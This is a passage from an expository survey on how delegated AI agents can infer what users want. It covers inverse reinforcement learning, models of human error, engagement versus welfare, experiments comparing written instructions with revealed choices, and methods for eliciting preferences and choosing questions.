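It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from consistency. The artificial consumers had the same budget as the real people, faced a similar range of prices, and always spent the whole budget. The original Chronos-2 had not been trained on data with these features. Training a version on random affordable bundles that ignore GARP would have separated the effect of consistent preferences from the effect of learning how budgets work, but Aguiar and Kashaev did not do this.

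The trained model forecasts what a person will buy, but it doesn't produce a utility function. The forecast includes any mistakes the person tends to make, so an agent that bought the forecast bundle would repeat them.

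## Separating what a user wants from the user's mistakes

Suppose a user orders dessert through a delivery agent every night but tells the agent that they want to eat less sugar. The orders are consistent, so a utility function that values dessert fits them, and an agent that learns only from the orders will keep buying it. This is right if the user enjoys dessert and only feels they ought to cut down, but wrong if each order is a lapse they regret by morning.

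### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. A program then learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) describes which reward functions make a given policy optimal and gives three algorithms for finding one.

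Many reward functions fit a user's choices even if the user never makes a mistake. A function that gives every action the same reward, such as zero, fits any choices, just as a constant utility function fits any purchases. Assuming that more of each good is better rules out constant functions for purchases, but that assumption doesn't help when the question is whether the user wants more dessert. The unit of reward is also arbitrary, as it is for utility.

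Some of this ambiguity is harmless, and more varied data can remove much of the rest. If the user still orders dessert when it costs $15 or takes an hour to arrive, a reward of zero no longer looks plausible. But this reasoning assumes that the user chooses well. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that without such an assumption, no amount of observed behaviour is enough to determine what the user wants.

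### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Their argument has five steps:

1. A person's behaviour depends on a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns wants into actions, including all the person's biases. If π is the policy, then p(R) = π.
2. An observer sees only π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation cannot help.
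3. For any reward function at all, some planner produces π. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs π.
4. The observer therefore can't rule out any reward function without assuming something about the planner.
5. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit.

Here are four explanations of the dessert orders:

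| Reward | Planner | What an agent serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for ordering dessert, 0 for skipping it | Picks the action with the highest reward | Order dessert |
| −1 for ordering, 0 for skipping | Picks the action with the lowest reward | Skip dessert |
| 0 for everything | Orders dessert regardless of the reward | Anything |
| Health matters more than the pleasure of dessert | Gives in to cravings | Skip dessert |

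All four predict dessert every night, so the agent can't test them against each other by waiting for more orders.

For the fifth step, Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward turns any explanation that fits into a program for the behaviour, so no such explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The first three explanations in the table add only a few lines to that shortest program, so they are close to the minimum length. The fourth is probably longer, because it has to describe how human self-control fails. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but label it a conjecture.

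Even without the conjecture, simplicity can't identify the correct explanation of a user's behavior. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner seek the lowest reward leaves the behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. The correct explanation therefore always has an alternative that is about as simple but would lead an agent to do the opposite of what the user wants.

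Nobody believes that the user hates dessert and always picks what they hate. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and how they go wrong. Their result is a problem for an agent without such assumptions, but it doesn't show that an agent with good ones will fail.

### Assuming a model of human error

One approach is to include the user's mistakes in the model of how they choose. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for temptation and false beliefs. It models temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience.

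Suppose k is 1, and dessert gives the user 10 units of pleasure at once and takes away 16 the next day. At the moment of ordering, the dessert is worth 10 − 16/2 = 2, so the user orders it. A day earlier, it was worth 10/2 − 16/3, or about −0.3, so the user planned to skip it. The model explains both the orders and the wish to eat less sugar. Without discounting, the dessert is worth −6.

Evans and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people walking through a small town to find a meal. One walker heads for a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut shop on the way. Another takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Their program starts with a range of possible preferences, beliefs and degrees of impatience, and works out which combinations best explain the route. In one example the walker chose donuts two times out of three, but the program gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the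 cafe. A program that allowed only for random error inferred that they preferred donuts.

A probability of 0.59 is a weak basis for action, and it depends on the program's prior probability of random error. Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations for the two routes, and they rated temptation highest. This shows that the program's conclusions are similar to those of onlookers, but it can't show that onlookers are right about what someone wants.

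False beliefs need similar treatment. A user may book a hotel because they wrongly think breakfast is included. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites a method by Gong and Zhang that infers people's reward function and their beliefs about how the world works at the same time. False beliefs could be easier for a shopping agent to detect than temptation, because the agent can often tell the user that breakfast costs extra and see if they change their mind.

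### Learning the errors from cases with a known goal

A developer who doesn't know which errors people make could try to learn them from choices where the user's goal is known. Suppose a user says they want the printer with the lowest total cost over two years, and then picks a cheap one with expensive ink. The choice shows that the user overlooks running costs. The agent can correct for this when the same user buys a coffee machine that takes capsules.

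In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the biases of simulated agents moving around a grid. They trained a neural network to imitate how an agent plans, using tasks with known rewards, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the agent's behaviour in new tasks. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the network planned imprecisely, which reduced accuracy by far more than learning the biases improved it.

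The method also assumes that people plan the same way in similar tasks. This is plausible for printers and coffee machines, but it is much less plausible that we could learn anything about someone's self-control with dessert from their mistakes about printer ink.

More recent work estimates preferences and errors together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) studied language models given personas with intended preferences. A model that estimated both their preferences and their decision errors generally predicted new choices better than one that assumed they acted optimally on the intended preferences. It also did better than one that kept the intended preferences and added only noise. This is useful for forecasting, but by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, two explanations can predict choices equally well and still imply completely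 different preferences.

### Using speech and experiments

The user in the dessert example also made a statement about sugar, but speech is behaviour too, so the statement doesn't settle on its own what the user wants. A perverse planner that always picks what it hates could also say the opposite of what it wants. To learn from the statement, the agent has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. Most people would grant this mild assumption, though a user may also say such things because they sound sensible.

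An agent can also experiment. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies when this is necessary. In its model, a user repeatedly picks among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the picks. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal half the time, but the user remembers two in five bad meals as good, so 70% of its meals seem good to them. They will order exactly as an unbiased user would from a restaurant where 70% really are good, and the paper proves that no method based only on the orders can distinguish between the two users.

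This bias may not do much harm. If it affects every restaurant equally, the best restaurant still looks best, and the user's main mistake is paying too much for quality. Confirmation bias is worse. The more the user already believes in a restaurant, the more readily they dismiss bad meals there, and Biechy and colleagues show that such a user can get stuck on a worse option forever.

They also show that an observer can detect confirmation bias by making the option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user who was confident at the start keeps ordering it. The number of failures needed is finite and can be calculated in advance. Few users would accept an agent that deliberately gave them bad meals, though. A delegated agent could also ask for a rating after each meal, which the observer in this model can't do.

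### What a wrong error model does

Every error model will be wrong to some extent, so it matters how quickly the conclusions deteriorate as the model's error grows. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyzes this for the standard models. A program that assumes perfect choices is not robust to any departure from that assumption. A program that assumes noisy choices, as in the logit formula, still identifies the best actions as long as the user takes them more often than any others and has some chance of taking every action. It can also recover the full ranking of policies if its only mistake is about how noisy the choices are.

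If the orders are lapses, the dessert user fails this condition, because they take the worse action every night. A program that treats errors as noise will then infer that dessert is best, with more confidence after each order.

In a second paper, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that small errors can be just as damaging. Suppose the program assumes that the user gives tomorrow's rewards 90% of the weight of today's, but the true figure is 95%. Consider two reward functions for dessert:

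| Reward tonight | Reward tomorrow | Total if tomorrow counts 90% | Total if tomorrow counts 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 91 | −100 | 1 | −4 |

If the first function is the user's own, the user orders dessert. The program can't tell the first function from the second, because both give a total of 1 at 90%. If the program chooses the second and the agent then plans with the correct figure of 95%, the agent will refuse a dessert that the user wants.

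The problem remains even with a closer guess. If the program assumes 94.9%, rewards of 1,899 tonight and −2,000 tomorrow have the same effect. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in this figure, however small, can lead to a reward function about as far from the true one as an unrelated function. They prove the same for errors about what an action leads to.

These are worst cases, and they depend on allowing any reward function, even an implausible one in which a dessert gives 1,899 units of pleasure and then takes away 2,000. A program that considers only plausible rewards may avoid the problem, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge, but then the user's true reward has to be among the ones it considers. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found that small biases can cause unlimited errors, but they identified conditions under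 which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model. Skalse and Abate object that one of these conditions is hard to interpret, and that another, that a single reward fits best, rarely holds in practice. It isn't clear which result better describes ordinary purchases.

Simulations suggest that wrong assumptions about a person's mistakes often matter more than the mistakes themselves. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared programs that knew a simulated person's bias with programs that always assumed noisy choices. The loss from assuming the wrong bias was much greater than the differences between biases. For example, a person who looks only four steps ahead may walk to a small nearby reward because they don't notice a large one further away. A program that assumes noisy choices infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. When the program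 knew the bias, some irrational behaviour revealed more about what the person wanted than rational behaviour did.

The model also has to suit users who are still learning, such as new investors. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a learner whose average regret vanishes over time and assumes nothing else about them. The learner's behaviour reveals their favourite action in each situation, but generally nothing about how they rank the others. If we assume that the learner follows the noisy-choice model, we can bound the error in the whole reward function. As the paper points out, real people don't fit that model well, because it requires them to know the exact value of every action.

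### When more engagement means less welfare

Online platforms face the dessert problem on a large scale because they observe what people watch and click, but not whether they are glad they did. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that tries to make its users happy and measures their happiness by how long they stay.

Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self gets a value v from each item until it loses interest, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average. Time spent on an item costs W, the value of doing something else. After each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive self moves straight on to the next one, whether or not the reflective self wants to stop. The expected length of a visit is

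T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and its expected value to the reflective self is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The second term in each formula is the time after the reflective self has lost interest. If S would be negative, the reflective self stays away from the platform.

Suppose that v is 3, W is 1 and the reflective self stays interested for five items on average. The platform then makes its content harder to put down, which raises p:

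| Chance that an item pulls the user on (p) | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

The user views more and more content but gets less and less value from it, then suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with exactly zero value.

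Engagement can also rise for good reasons. If p stays at 0 and the platform finds content that interests the user for nine items, the visit again lasts nine items, but its value is 18 instead of 6. A program could predict the length of every visit perfectly without distinguishing between these two cases. What the user gets out of a visit depends on why they stayed, which is the argument for inferring the mental states behind clicks as well as predicting the clicks.

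Cutting p to zero isn't always right either, because content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. A visit can also be too long even when the user isn't acting on impulse, for example when a tutorial is spread over ten videos and one would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement works reasonably well if no content has a strong pull and all of it is about equally valuable.

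These results don't depend on the platform's motives. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in that reorders a feed on the user's behalf would make the same mistake if it had only behavioural data. A delegated agent that counts accepted suggestions as successes would make it too. Their main remedy is to ask users how satisfied they are. Survey answers are much scarcer than clicks, so they suggest using the answers to learn when engagement is a good guide to what users want. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to leave.

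### Which preference is the true one

Kleinberg and colleagues write that a user could be said to have two inconsistent sets of preferences, and they choose to treat those of the reflective self as the real ones. Data alone could not have determined which set to treat as real. Researchers disagree about the standard for judging what a user really wants, and the main candidates are the user's choices, considered judgement and welfare.

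*Beyond revealed preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) defines welfare by choice. It counts x as unambiguously chosen over y if, roughly, the person never chooses y when x is available. Suppose the user orders dessert at nine in the evening but leaves it out when planning the week's meals on Sunday morning. Neither option is then unambiguously chosen over the other, so the agent can't use this standard to decide between them. The standard still ranks options that the user treats consistently, such as a chocolate cake they always pick over a lemon one. Bernheim and Rangel show that under weak assumptions these rankings contain no cycles, and that no other standard can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice. Bernheim defends the approach by arguing that attempts to define welfare as well-being, whether measured or inferred from choices, run into serious conceptual difficulties.

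The user's choices alone don't show whether the Sunday plan or the evening order reflects what they want, but on reflection they would endorse the plan and consider the order a lapse. Evans and colleagues reason similarly about someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. But people's reflective judgements can also be wrong. Someone planning meals on a full stomach may underestimate how much they will enjoy dessert. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values depend on the order of the questions, and some preferences may form only during the questioning.

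Welfare means what is good for the user, whatever they choose or think. In a 2020 paper on AI and values, the philosopher Iason Gabriel lists a person's interests as a possible target for AI, separate from their instructions, intentions, revealed preferences and informed preferences. An agent that served the user's interests might refuse to order dessert for a diabetic who had never mentioned sugar. The agent would need a theory of what is good for people, and the user might not share it.

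The choice of standard makes no difference for many purchases. Someone who overlooks the price of ink will usually choose another printer once they see the total, and will be better off and agree that they are. The choice does matter in cases of temptation, where the agent's power matters too. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that an agent that serves an irrational person's preferences has a reason to take decisions away from them. If the agent is wrong about which choices are mistakes, it will block things the user really wants.

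The dessert user can limit this risk by telling the agent to refuse dessert orders until a day after they ask it to lift the ban. If the hyperbolic discounting example describes them correctly, they will never ask, because a day ahead they always prefer to skip dessert. If they simply like dessert, they will ask and miss one evening's dessert.

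## Instructions compared with choices

A delegated agent can learn what a user wants from what the user says or from what the user chooses. Economists call the first a stated preference, whether given in words, ratings or instructions, and the second a revealed preference. The dessert user shows that the two can conflict. Even when they don't, one may describe the user much better than the other.

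In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared instructions with choices in an online experiment with 267 people. Each person first made 13 choices between two gambles, such as $3 for certain or an 80% chance of $4. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar gambles for them, and they could look back at their choices while writing. Finally, they decided whether an agent acting for them should receive their instructions or the list of their choices.

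To test the agents, Ellis and Huang gave Claude Opus 4.5 either the instructions or the earlier choices and asked it to pick a gamble from each of 13 new pairs. The subjects picked from the same pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use their answers to score the agents. The match rate is the share of pairs on which agent and subject picked the same gamble.

Two random draws determined each subject's payment. The first selected one of four sets of decisions: those made by the agent given the choices, by the agent given the instructions, by whichever agent the subject had preferred, or by the subject. The second selected one gamble from that set, and the subject received whatever it paid.

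| Information used to predict the subject | Match rate |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The subject's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, using a standard economic model instead of Claude | 75% |

The three-point gap between choices and instructions is statistically clear but small, at about 0.4 of a question in 13. Claude scored 65% with no information about the subject. Instructions raised that by six points and choices by nine, so the gap looks larger when compared with these gains.

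No method could have come close to 100%, because people don't answer such questions consistently. Agranov and Ortoleva, whose 2017 study supplied several of the harder pairs, found that most people sometimes changed their answer when asked the same question again.

The economic model in the last row has only two unknowns for each person, their risk aversion and the noise in their choices. It did as well as Claude, so a short program would have been enough for this task. Some earlier language models, by contrast, learned less from Kim and colleagues' simulated users than conventional methods did.

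### Why two choices can match a page of instructions

The 13 pairs differed greatly in how much a person's choice revealed about their preferences. In one easy pair, the first option paid $1.50 or $1.15 with equal chance, while the second usually paid $0.25 and never more than $1.55. Nearly everyone picks the first, so that choice reveals little about them. With two choices from easy pairs like this, the agent did worse than the 71% achieved with instructions, but two choices from harder pairs were enough to match it.

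Two of the harder pairs show how this works:

| Pair | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First | 25% chance of $2.80, 50% of $2.25, 25% of $1.60 | 50% chance of $4.50, 50% of $0.50 |
| Second | 25% chance of $3.85, 75% of $1.90 | 50% chance of $4.70, 50% of $0.80 |

Suppose the subject's utility from x dollars is x¹⁻ʳ/(1 − r), where r measures risk aversion. The safer gamble is better in the first pair if r is above about 0.30, and in the second if r is above about 0.53. Someone who chooses the safer gamble in the first pair and the riskier one in the second therefore has an r between about 0.30 and 0.53. Hardly anyone could write down that range, and "I'm fairly careful" narrows r much less. Further choices improved the predictions by less and less.

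### What the subjects left out

Instructions written by Claude worked about as well as the choices, so written language itself was not the problem. Ellis and Huang had Claude describe each subject's preferences from the 13 choices, following the same directions the subjects had received. A second copy of Claude, reading only that description, matched the subject 73% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from the 74% achieved with the choices themselves.

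The subjects' instructions averaged 239 characters and Claude's averaged 1,546. The words "highest" and "chance" were five times as common in the subjects' instructions, and "expected" and "value" were seven times as common in Claude's. The word "highest" can mislead an agent. In one test pair, the first gamble paid either $15 or $11.50 with equal chance, and the second paid $15.50 with a 25% chance and $2.50 otherwise. An agent told to go for the highest payout would take the second gamble, which is worth $7.50 less on average. On easy pairs like this one, the agent with instructions matched the subject 95% of the time and the agent with choices 99%.

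Ellis and Huang conclude that people find it hard to put their preferences into words. But Claude wrote over six times as much as the subjects did, so some subjects may have stopped early. Ellis and Huang also found that the two agents agreed more often when a subject's instructions resembled Claude's, but the resemblance explained only about 2% of the variation in agreement. The results also depended on who wrote the instructions. When they repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its own instructions did no better than the subjects', at 71%, but it reached 74% with Claude's.

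An agent could draft a description from the user's past choices and let the user correct it. The experiment didn't include the correction step, so we don't know whether users would improve the draft or make it worse.

### Who gains most from showing their choices

Choices helped most with people whose behaviour departed from expected utility theory. For example, many people who prefer a certain $3 to an 80% chance of $4 also prefer a 20% chance of $4 to a 25% chance of $3. This violates the independence axiom, because the second pair of options is the first with both chances divided by four. If u(0) is zero, the first preference means that u(3) is greater than 0.8u(4), so 0.25u(3) must be greater than 0.2u(4), and they should prefer the 25% chance of $3.

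Each subject had four chances to show a reversal of this general kind. A quarter of the subjects showed none, and 23% showed three or four. For subjects with no reversals, the fitted match rates are almost the same, 77% with instructions and 78% with choices. For subjects with four reversals, the rates are 61% with instructions and 68% with choices.

Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have more to explain about their preferences. Someone who follows expected utility theory only has to explain how they value money, while someone who reverses also has to explain how they treat probabilities. The choices of someone who reverses reflect both without any explanation.

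Careless answers could also produce reversals, since a subject who chose at random would show two of the four on average. Carelessness would explain why both agents did worse with these subjects. It doesn't easily explain why the gap widened, because random choices should pull both match rates towards 50%. But it could if these subjects wrote their instructions even more carelessly than they chose.

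### Few people know which works better for them

The agent with choices did better for 46% of subjects and the agent with instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Among the subjects for whom one agent was better, 56% had picked it, which is not significantly better than chance.

The subjects mostly acted on what they believed. When asked later how well each agent would predict them, 82% rated the one they had picked at least as high as the other. But the estimates were often wrong. Subjects who picked instructions thought, on average, that instructions worked better for them, when in fact choices did. Those who picked choices were right, on average, that choices worked better, but they greatly overestimated the difference.

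They had little information, because they had to decide before either agent made a prediction. With only 13 test questions, one lucky match can also decide which agent counts as better, so some of the "wrong" picks may have been sensible choices of an agent that scored just one question lower.

People also misjudge how much to leave to an agent. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 participants played bargaining games with three kinds of AI help. They preferred an adviser whose suggestions they could change, but earned the most on average in games where they could let the AI act for them.

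### When the instructions and the choices disagree

A real agent will often have both a user's instructions and examples of their choices. On 25% of the test questions, Claude made one prediction from a subject's instructions alone and the opposite one from their choices alone. When it was given both, its prediction matched the one from the instructions in 67% of these conflicts. For GPT-5.4, the two predictions conflicted on 28% of questions, and its prediction from both sources matched the one from the instructions in 49% of those cases.

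The match rates imply that the choices gave the right answer in roughly 56% of Claude's conflicts. If Claude's preference for the instructions were unrelated to which source was right, adding the instructions would lower its match rate from 74% to about 72%. An earlier draft of the paper, based on 147 subjects, reported that an agent with both sources performed significantly worse than one with choices alone.

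Ellis and Huang attribute the difference between the two models to training. Anthropic trains Claude partly on written principles, and Ellis and Huang think this makes Claude give more weight to a user's stated goals. Their explanation is a guess, since the models differ in many other ways.

Whether Claude made a mistake depends on what counts as correct. The experiment scores an agent by the subject's later choices. Suppose a subject wrote "always take the higher average payment" and then, tired by the tenth pair, took the lower one. An agent that followed the instruction would lose a point. Under the same scoring, the dessert user's agent would do best by ordering dessert. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that temptation, or the wish to look good, could make stated and revealed preferences differ in a way that leaves the true preference unclear.

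The test favours choices in a second way, because the earlier and later questions had the same format. An agent that had seen only choices between gambles would have no information about the user's preferences for flights, while an instruction such as "I hate uncertainty" applies to both. The stakes were low, with most prizes under $10 and none above $47. The match rate also counts every miss equally, although a miss costs the user little when the gambles are almost equally good and a lot when they differ by $7.50.

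### Instructions for an agent that negotiates

The instructions discussed so far only had to describe what the user wants, but a negotiating agent may also need to know how to get it. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) asked each participant to write a "strategic playbook" for an AI agent that would haggle over a used Toyota Camry, once for the buyer and once for the seller. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so they had $4,000 to divide if they made a deal. If they didn't, neither gained anything.

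The bonus was the average of the two agents' gains divided by 1,000. Winning the full $4,000 in both roles would have paid $4, and splitting it evenly would have paid $2. Participants could run practice negotiations as often as they liked before submitting. They all had the same goal and the same facts about the car, so differences in taste should not have affected the results.

According to eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by a company that sells simulated shoppers, 299 people wrote instructions for AI agents and another 304 negotiated directly. The variance of the outcomes was 16.5% higher among the agents. The standard deviation was only about 8% higher, but it is notable that delegation did not narrow the spread even though every agent ran on the same model. About 35% of the human deals were even splits, compared with about 14% of the agents' deals.

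In notes on a talk that Imas gave under the paper's title, Bronevetsky (2026) reports that who wrote the instructions accounted for 73% of the variation in outcomes. The writers' measured traits, such as demographics and negotiating experience, explained 17%, and differences between the instructions explained 63%. According to eLLMo, women did worse than men when selling in person, but their selling agents did better than men's, even though the agents had no information about anyone's gender.

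*Agentic Interactions* uses the term "machine fluency" for the skill of instructing an agent to pursue one's own objective. The experiment shows why this skill differs from knowing what one wants. Every participant knew that they wanted as much of the $4,000 as possible, but some got much less than others. A more capable model made little difference, according to Imas's slides.

According to Bronevetsky's notes, the spread should shrink as companies train agents specifically to negotiate, because the wording of the instructions will then matter less. Users can also get help writing their instructions. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed each participant about what they were trading, their asking prices and their negotiating style, and the answers shaped the instructions for that person's trading agent. Neither the training nor the interview helps a user who can't say how much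 the car is worth to them.

### Where to start with a new user

A new user has given the agent no instructions and made no choices in front of it. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compare three sources from which an agent could learn how much risk to take:

| Source | Example | Advantage | Problem |
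|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | "How willing are you to take risks?" | Quick, and needs no records | People misremember events and give answers that make them look good |
| Observed behaviour | Trades in the user's investment app | Real decisions of the kind the agent will make | The records may omit the options the user rejected, or why |
| Population averages | How much insurance people usually buy | Available before the user does anything | Many users differ from the average of their group |

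Self-reports vary in quality. Someone asked how early they reached the airport on their last ten trips will probably get several wrong, but general questions work surprisingly well. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite research by Dohmen and others on about 22,000 Germans, whose answers to a plain question about their willingness to take risks were a fairly reliable guide to their overall attitude to risk.

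They advise against giving the user a quiz of hypothetical gambles, although that might seem the most scientific method. In a 2002 experiment by Holt and Laury, people took fewer risks when the money was real, and the difference grew with the stakes. Different quizzes also rank the same people differently by how cautious they are, so adding a fixed correction to everyone's score can't solve the problem.

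This can be reconciled with Ellis and Huang's finding that subjects revealed more through gambles than through words. Their gambles paid real money, and the agent only had to predict more gambles. Clatterbuck and colleagues ask whether answers about gambles predict what people do elsewhere, and the evidence that they do is poor. An investment agent could learn a lot from a user's actual trades and very little from an imaginary coin toss on a sign-up page.

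They propose starting with a rough self-report and refining it. The user rates their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and the agent assigns them to one of five classes. For an international flight, it would get someone who answered 0 or 1 to the airport six hours early, someone who answered 4 to 6 three hours early, and someone who answered 9 or 10 one hour early. It would then adjust to what the user does, separately for each area of life. Dohmen and others found correlations of about 0.5 between people's attitudes to risk in areas such as driving, health and money, so a person's attitude in one area accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in another.

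Clatterbuck and colleagues have not tested this scheme and call for more research on it. They also raise the ethical objection that an agent starting from group averages would be stereotyping its user. A self-report avoids this because it describes only the person who gave it.

### Rules in words, trade-offs in choices

Instructions work best for rules and exceptions. "Never book a flight that lands after midnight" takes a second to write, but an agent might need years of bookings to infer it. Even then, the agent couldn't tell whether the traveller had a firm rule or morning flights had just been cheap. Past choices also don't show what a user wants in situations that haven't come up. A traveller who has always taken the cheapest ticket may want the fastest one to a funeral, and only the traveller can tell the agent that this trip is different.

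Choices convey trade-offs better than instructions do. In the first section's example, the traveller preferred a nine-hour flight for $310 to a six-hour flight for $420, both refundable, so saving an hour is worth less than about $37 to them. They might never have worked out that figure themselves. A few more bookings at other fares would narrow the range.

This suggests a way to settle conflicts between instructions and choices. If a user has written "nothing over $200" but often pays $230, the agent should respect the limit or ask about it, because the user may have set it to stop exactly those purchases. If the user has written "I care more about comfort than price" but keeps choosing the cheapest seat, the bookings are probably the better guide. The instructions in Ellis and Huang's experiment were mostly of this second type, because gambles involve little except trade-offs. Claude's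 tendency to follow the instructions was therefore unhelpful there, but it could be right for an agent whose user has set a spending limit. An experiment that mixed firm rules with trade-offs would show whether current models can distinguish them.

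## Choosing which questions to ask

In Ellis and Huang's experiment, answers to two well-chosen questions predicted people's later choices as well as their written instructions did, while answers to two easy questions added little. An agent that can question its user therefore has to decide what to ask and when to stop and act. Decision analysts studied how to choose questions long before AI agents existed, and three of their procedures are still in common use.

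### Three classical procedures

The first section used a standard gamble to give the nonstop flight a utility of 0.8. An investment agent might ask, "What chance of winning $1,000, and otherwise nothing, would be as good as a certain $500?" If the user answers 60%, $500 has a utility of 0.6 on a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for $1,000. An agent that uses this number will take a certain $500 over a 55% chance of $1,000, although the gamble pays $50 more on average.

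However, people tend to give too much weight to small chances and too little to medium and large ones. A user who treats a 60% chance as if it were 50% would give the same answer even if the second $500 were worth as much to them as the first. The agent can't tell this user from one who dislikes risk. One remedy is to ask the user to compare gambles that have the same chances, such as coin tosses, and differ only in their prizes. The weight the user gives to a 50% chance then appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

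Swing weighting finds the weights of an additive utility function. The hotels in the earlier example cost from $95 to $390 a night, were 5 to 45 minutes' walk from the conference, and had ratings from 6.9 to 9.3. The agent asks the user to imagine a hotel that is worst on all three attributes, then asks which attribute they would most like to change from worst to best. This user picks the price, and the agent gives that swing 100 points. The user then rates the other swings against it. They would pay $40 for a rating point and $2 to save a minute, so they should give about 33 points to the rating and 27 to the walk. The agent can convert these answers back into dollars. The price swing is $295, so 33 points are worth about $97, or about $40 for each of the 2.4 rating points.

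The answers depend on the ranges, and people tend to adjust too little when the ranges change. Suppose the $390 hotel sells out. The price swing shrinks to $110 and the shortest walk is 8 minutes, so the user should now give 87 points to the rating and 67 to the walk. If they repeat 33 and 27 because price still feels three times as important, the agent infers that a rating point is worth $15 and a minute 80 cents. It then books the cheapest hotel, and the user loses the equivalent of $60 a night.

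In a pairwise comparison, the agent asks only which of two options the user prefers. The answer to "Would you pay $96 more for a flight that is three hours shorter?" shows whether an hour is worth more than $32 to the user. If the agent knows only that this value is between $0 and $64, it can ask about the middle of the remaining range each time, and five answers will narrow the range to $2.

This is easier for the user than naming a probability or a number of points, but the last few questions are the hardest to answer reliably. By the fifth question, the two flights differ by at most $6 in value to the user. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people's contradictory choices occur mostly between items they value almost equally. Choices are also biased. Amos Tversky and colleagues found in 1988 that people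 give the most important attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they name the amount that would make the options equal. A traveller who considers price most important may therefore appear to value time less in comparisons than in direct answers.

### What an answer is worth

Asking about the middle of the range is a simple kind of adaptive questioning, in which each question depends on the answers so far. With several attributes and unreliable answers, the agent needs a more general rule. It usually starts by assigning a probability to each kind of user, then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each answer, as Arcanjo and colleagues did after each choice.

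Suppose an agent has to book a weekend hotel and doesn't know whether the user wants rest or nightlife. Both are equally likely.

| Hotel | Value if the user wants rest | Value if the user wants nightlife | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country inn | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Downtown | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Suburban | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it should book the suburban hotel, which has an expected value of 6.5. If it asks and the answer is always right, it books the country inn half the time and the downtown hotel the other half. The expected value is then (10 + 9)/2 = 9.5, so a perfect answer is worth 3.

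Suppose the answer is right only 80% of the time, perhaps because the user replies in a hurry. If the user says "rest", the probability that they want rest rises from 50% to 80%. The country inn is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, more than either alternative. If the user says "nightlife", the downtown hotel is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8. The two answers are equally likely, so the expected value after asking is 8.1 and the question is worth 1.6.

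In general, the value of a question is

value = Σ P(answer) × (expected value of the best option given that answer) − (expected value of the best option now)

The agent should ask only if this exceeds the utility lost by asking. If asking loses 1 unit, the 80% question is worth asking. If it loses 2, the agent should book the suburban hotel without asking. For an answer that is right with probability q, the formula gives 7q − 4 in this example, so when asking loses 2 units, the answer must be right more than 86% of the time to justify asking. Below 57%, the answer is worth nothing, because the agent would book the suburban hotel whatever the user said.

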